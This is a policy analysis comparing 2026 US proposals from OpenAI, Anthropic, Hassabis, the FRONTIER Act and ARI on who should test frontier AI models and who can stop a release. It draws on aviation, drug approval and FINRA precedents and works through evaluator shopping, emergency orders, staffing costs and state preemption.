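In 2026, American companies, legislators and campaigners published rival plans for who should run the tests that a law requires and who should decide what happens when a model does badly. Several of the plans borrowed from the way governments oversee aircraft, medicines or stockbrokers.

### Five plans and their authors

Once CAISI has enough staff, OpenAI would have it test the most capable models before release, but would leave the release decision to the developer. Anthropic would make each developer engage an independent evaluator, and offers legislators several ways to let a government agency act on the findings. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, called in July for a standards body funded by developers. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority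 (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Three of the five plans come from companies that sell frontier models and so have a commercial stake in the rules. The other two come from legislators and campaigners. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would give the work to government examiners at first and might let private verifiers join them later.

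| Plan | Who tests | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for their annual audits | CAISI, working with developers | Nobody | No need, since the findings are only advice |
| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator | Developers, a common fund or the government | Developers' own frameworks, with agency guidance | An agency or a court, depending on the option | Fast-track court review |
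| Hassabis | The standards body | Developers | The standards body, under federal oversight | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | Unsettled; FINRA's decisions can go to the SEC and then to court |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Not spelled out, but developers hire the verifiers | A Commerce Department official, who also approves verifiers' methods | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | A hearing, then a federal court |
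| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by verifiers | The government; developers pay verifiers through a fund | A federal regulator | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | The government must persuade a court |

The companies' plans fit their interests to different degrees. OpenAI would keep the final decision on releasing its own models, and Hassabis would have the regulated companies fund their regulator. Anthropic's plan would let others stop its releases, but it would also bind its competitors.

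Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block releases from the first day. Anthropic's published framework is less definite, saying that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous models but that legislators could begin with something lighter.

### Keeping a promise and promising enough

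About five companies build frontier models, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that government officials could assess so few themselves. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do. The US government does this for cloud computing, where private firms check the security of services that agencies want to buy. Government testers would also have easier access to classified information about weapons, and the company they were examining would not pay them. The institute accepts that the work could become too much for them as developers release more versions and use more models internally.

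Supporters of private verifiers worry more about tests going out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, favours competing verifiers who improve their methods and lose their licences if their work fails. These are good reasons to keep the tests out of a statute, but weaker reasons to prefer private testers, because a government laboratory can also change its tests quickly.

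ARI separates the question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework from the question of whether that framework is good enough. A developer that promised one afternoon of testing for biological weapons risks and did it would pass on the first question but fail on the second. ARI would let private verifiers help only with the first, because the second is a decision about public policy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an annual auditor answers the first question and a private verifier answers the second, using methods that the verifier proposed and the government approved.

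The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess a developer's whole safety system at least every six months, but would not have to test each model before release. A developer that released a model every three months might therefore release one or two between reports. If the verifier concluded that a new model had made the last report wrong, it would have seven days to file another. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessments by the time it released a new model. The verifier's review is more like a bank examination than a pre-release test. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which a release test would miss, but gives less assurance about any particular release.

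The verifiers would examine only developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company that spent $9 billion and built an equally dangerous model would need the annual audit but no verifier.

ARI starts with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of verifiers today. If such a market emerges, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer in every risk area. Later, the government would assign a second verifier to take over most of its own examinations. With two examinations in each of ARI's five risk areas, five developers would then need 50 examinations per round. The government would always do some of these itself, partly so that its staff could still tell good work from bad.

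Any of these testers would be an attractive target for spies. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of whom are former chief AI officials at the NSA and NIST, warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Dividing the work among several verifiers would limit what spies could learn from one break-in but give them more places to try.

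### Evaluator shopping

Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. This can make results worse even if every evaluator is honest.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each evaluator independently has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If the developer tries five evaluators and publishes only the most favorable result, the chance that at least one of them misses the danger is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent.

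| Rule | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| The government assigns one evaluator | 30% |
| The developer tries five and publishes the best result | 83% |
| The developer does the same, and the government assigns a sixth | 25% |
| The government assigns two evaluators, and both must pass the model | 9% |

The example assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all used the same tools, they would tend to miss the same dangers, so a developer would gain less by shopping among them, and a second opinion would protect the public less. A developer also doesn't need secret trials if it already knows which evaluator is lenient.

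Credit rating is the obvious precedent. Companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

Legislators can make it harder to shop for a favourable evaluator in several ways. The simplest is to require developers to disclose every evaluator they consulted, which would expose the four unfavourable results in the example. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking jobs with developers. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the examiners, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. With only five developers, a verifier with no other work would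 get at least 20 percent of its revenue from one of them, so ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

The best evidence that such remedies work comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the state's regulator in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by others. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating a red-teaming exercise.

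The FRONTIER Act has weaker protections. It requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, but each developer chooses its own verifier. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the penalty may come only after something has gone wrong.

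The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a disaster unless someone proves wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because few small firms would enter the business if one missed danger could lead to a $100 billion claim. ARI would give verifiers limited protection while government examiners check the same things, then reduce it once the public depends on the verifiers' work. ARI's arrangement is better because a careless verifier with permanent immunity would risk little more than its licence.

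### What the 737 MAX shows

The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

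In its 2020 final report on the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated wrongly. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

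The closest parallel to the Boeing case is a developer that tests its own models and reports the results to the government, which is still how much frontier testing works. Private AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since they would not work for the developer, but a verifier that gets most of its income from one developer might feel similar pressure.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem well by requiring a verifier to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The verifier must also describe any limits on its access.

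Delegation can leave a regulator unable to check the work, which is a good reason for ARI's rule that the government always do some of the examinations. But commercial flying in the United States became extremely safe while the FAA relied on delegation, and the agency could not easily have hired experts on every part of every aircraft.

The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator with the power to stop a product may not use it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them three days after the second crash. Officials find it hard to stop a popular product on the basis of a forecast, so it helps to decide in advance which test results would require them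 to stop a release. ARI would make developers write those conditions into their safety frameworks.

### What to borrow from drug approval and FINRA

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments as well as a licence. A drug company pays for its own trials, and the FDA's power to refuse the drug gives the company a strong reason to run them properly. The FDA can also stop a trial before the first patient takes the drug. Similarly, an AI regulator might test a model before staff start using it.

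Drug approval also handles evaluator shopping well. A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a new drug application, but it can't choose the reviewers, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees still make the agency partly dependent on the industry, which critics dislike.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug approval would work for frontier AI. One problem is that the product is hard to define when developers keep changing it. Another is that harm can spread to people who never chose to use it. Both problems also limit the comparison between AI pilots and drug trials. The harms are more uncertain than a drug's side effects. Several companies may contribute to one system, so it may be unclear who should apply for approval. In the earlier example of a hospital triage assistant, the applicant could be the frontier developer, the software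 firm or the hospital.

AI regulators could therefore charge developers fees and place the burden of proof on them, as drug regulators do, without relying on a single decision at the end. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of one model's result on one day.

Hassabis's plan would start quickly because developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He wanted the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the process had been shown to work, review would become a condition of release in the United States. With only one body, developers also could not shop around for another reviewer. As a private organisation, the body could probably pay staff more than the civil service does.

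FINRA is a less reassuring model for funding. It oversees about 3,000 firms, so it can usually offend one of them without risking much of its budget. A standards body funded equally by five AI developers would depend on each for a fifth of its budget. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that the public members' interests may change over time. They propose that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the writing of standards. They would also put funding and model access in one multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

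Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Trump administration officials were considering an independent regulator with input from industry. However, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* says a draft order calling for a self-regulatory body made no progress.

### When do the benefits outweigh the risk?

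The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which the EU's AI Act leaves open. Under its standard, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

That definition would let developers skip safeguards that are well worth their cost. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The model passes because its expected harm, $5 billion, is less than its benefits. A $50 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, or 50 times its cost, but the definition wouldn't require it. The definition would also let a more useful model be more dangerous. A better rule would require every safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs, and would also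 limit the total risk.

The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which might correct this. ARI would let its regulator raise safety margins but never lower them. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules after a quiet year, but if an early rule turned out to be far stricter than the danger justified, Congress would have to change it.

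The tests may matter more than the legal definition. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that whoever designs a benchmark for self-improving AI in effect decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop such testing methods with the companies. CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but it should make the final choice and publish its reasons, such as why a model that scores 80 on a test needs stronger safeguards than one that scores 70.

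### Stopping a model on Monday

Suppose an examiner finds that criminals can get past a popular hosted model's safeguards and use it to attack hospitals, but the developer disputes the finding and refuses to suspend the model.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend a fix, and the developer would have to publish the findings from a pre-release evaluation and explain its response. Nobody could order the developer to stop under the evaluation scheme, though victims could sue later. OpenAI would also bar government systems from using frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this combination workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophe. It also proposes a better rule for missed deadlines,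 under which CAISI could get a short extension before the developer was free to release the model.

The FRONTIER Act would give the verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model for up to 45 days, without warning the developer first if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

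During that time, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary then issued a final order, it would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. A company earning $55 million a day from the model could therefore lose about $2.5 billion before a judge looked at the evidence. The secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so the first review would not be very independent.

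ARI's emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. This seems a better balance than 45 days without a court, though officials would have little time to present classified test results, and a dangerous model could go back on sale if the court took too long.

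Anthropic offers another option, which would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. The agency could act only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if a risk assessment or independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for a president to punish a disliked company. But it would also stop officials from acting on a danger that intelligence agencies had found and the evaluator had missed. In June, officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from another company, and under this option they would probably have needed an independent evaluator to confirm the risk before acting.

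The oversight body Hassabis proposed could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Without legal protection, such a slowdown could lead to an antitrust suit like the one that followed Amodei's essay in September.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address the complaint that the government improvised with export controls in June. An official might try to avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as ordinary trade policy. A court would then have to decide whether the danger was a substantial part of the motive.

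The bill is weaker when a model is poorly safeguarded but disaster is not imminent. The developer must tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. But the bill leaves it to later regulations to determine when the developer has to make the changes. Until they do, a developer might comply just by explaining why it will do very little.

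### Enough people to do the work

CAISI's budget is about $15 million, and UK AISI's is about £80 million. Under voluntary agreements, both can choose which models to examine. Under a compulsory scheme, the testing body would have to examine every model covered, usually by a deadline.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each test takes 15 people six weeks. That comes to 1,800 weeks of work, or 40 full-time testers if each works 45 weeks a year. A standing team of ten at each developer would add 50 people, and designing new tests might take another 30. At $400,000 per person for pay and overheads, the 120 staff would cost $48 million a year, more than three times CAISI's budget.

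The Institute for Security and Technology expects skilled people to be harder to obtain than computing power. UK AISI's hardest hacking test supports this, since it took months to build but was cheap to run. The institute says the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act, implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill.

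The $100 million would pay for the 120 people in the example and leave $52 million for secure computers and other costs. But releases would still not be spread evenly through the year, and if all five developers submitted a model in the same month, CAISI would need 75 testers at once instead of 40. Under OpenAI's original rule, some of those models could go on sale without a completed test. Developers know months in advance that they will train a large model, so a law could make them book a testing slot before they start.

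Fees on developers could pay for all of this. If they split the $48 million equally, each would pay $9.6 million a year, about 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. The fees would give developers little influence over the results as long as the money went into a common fund and developers could not choose their testers.

Money would not remove every conflict of interest, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may want to do so again. A two-year ban on returning would reduce the temptation to be lenient but would discourage some good candidates. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making evaluation a profession with its own scholarships and stable careers, which would help but would take years.

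### Which department, and what happens to state laws?

Congress hasn't agreed on where the testers should work. Warner's bill would create a board in the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would create a new post there. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put its evaluation programme in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has classified computers and staff with security clearances. Commerce already has CAISI, which has relationships with developers. Either department could house the testers if the other had to lend it people and equipment.

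The plans also differ on whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the best measures in Anthropic's own framework. ARI would let states set stricter rules.

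The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Companies understandably want one set of rules, since testing a model once is cheaper than testing it separately for three states.

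However, the bill could leave a gap between state and federal rules. It does not delay preemption, but it gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on the work. If licensing took nine months, that requirement would begin 21 months after the bill became law. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's plan, under which state laws could disappear before the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.
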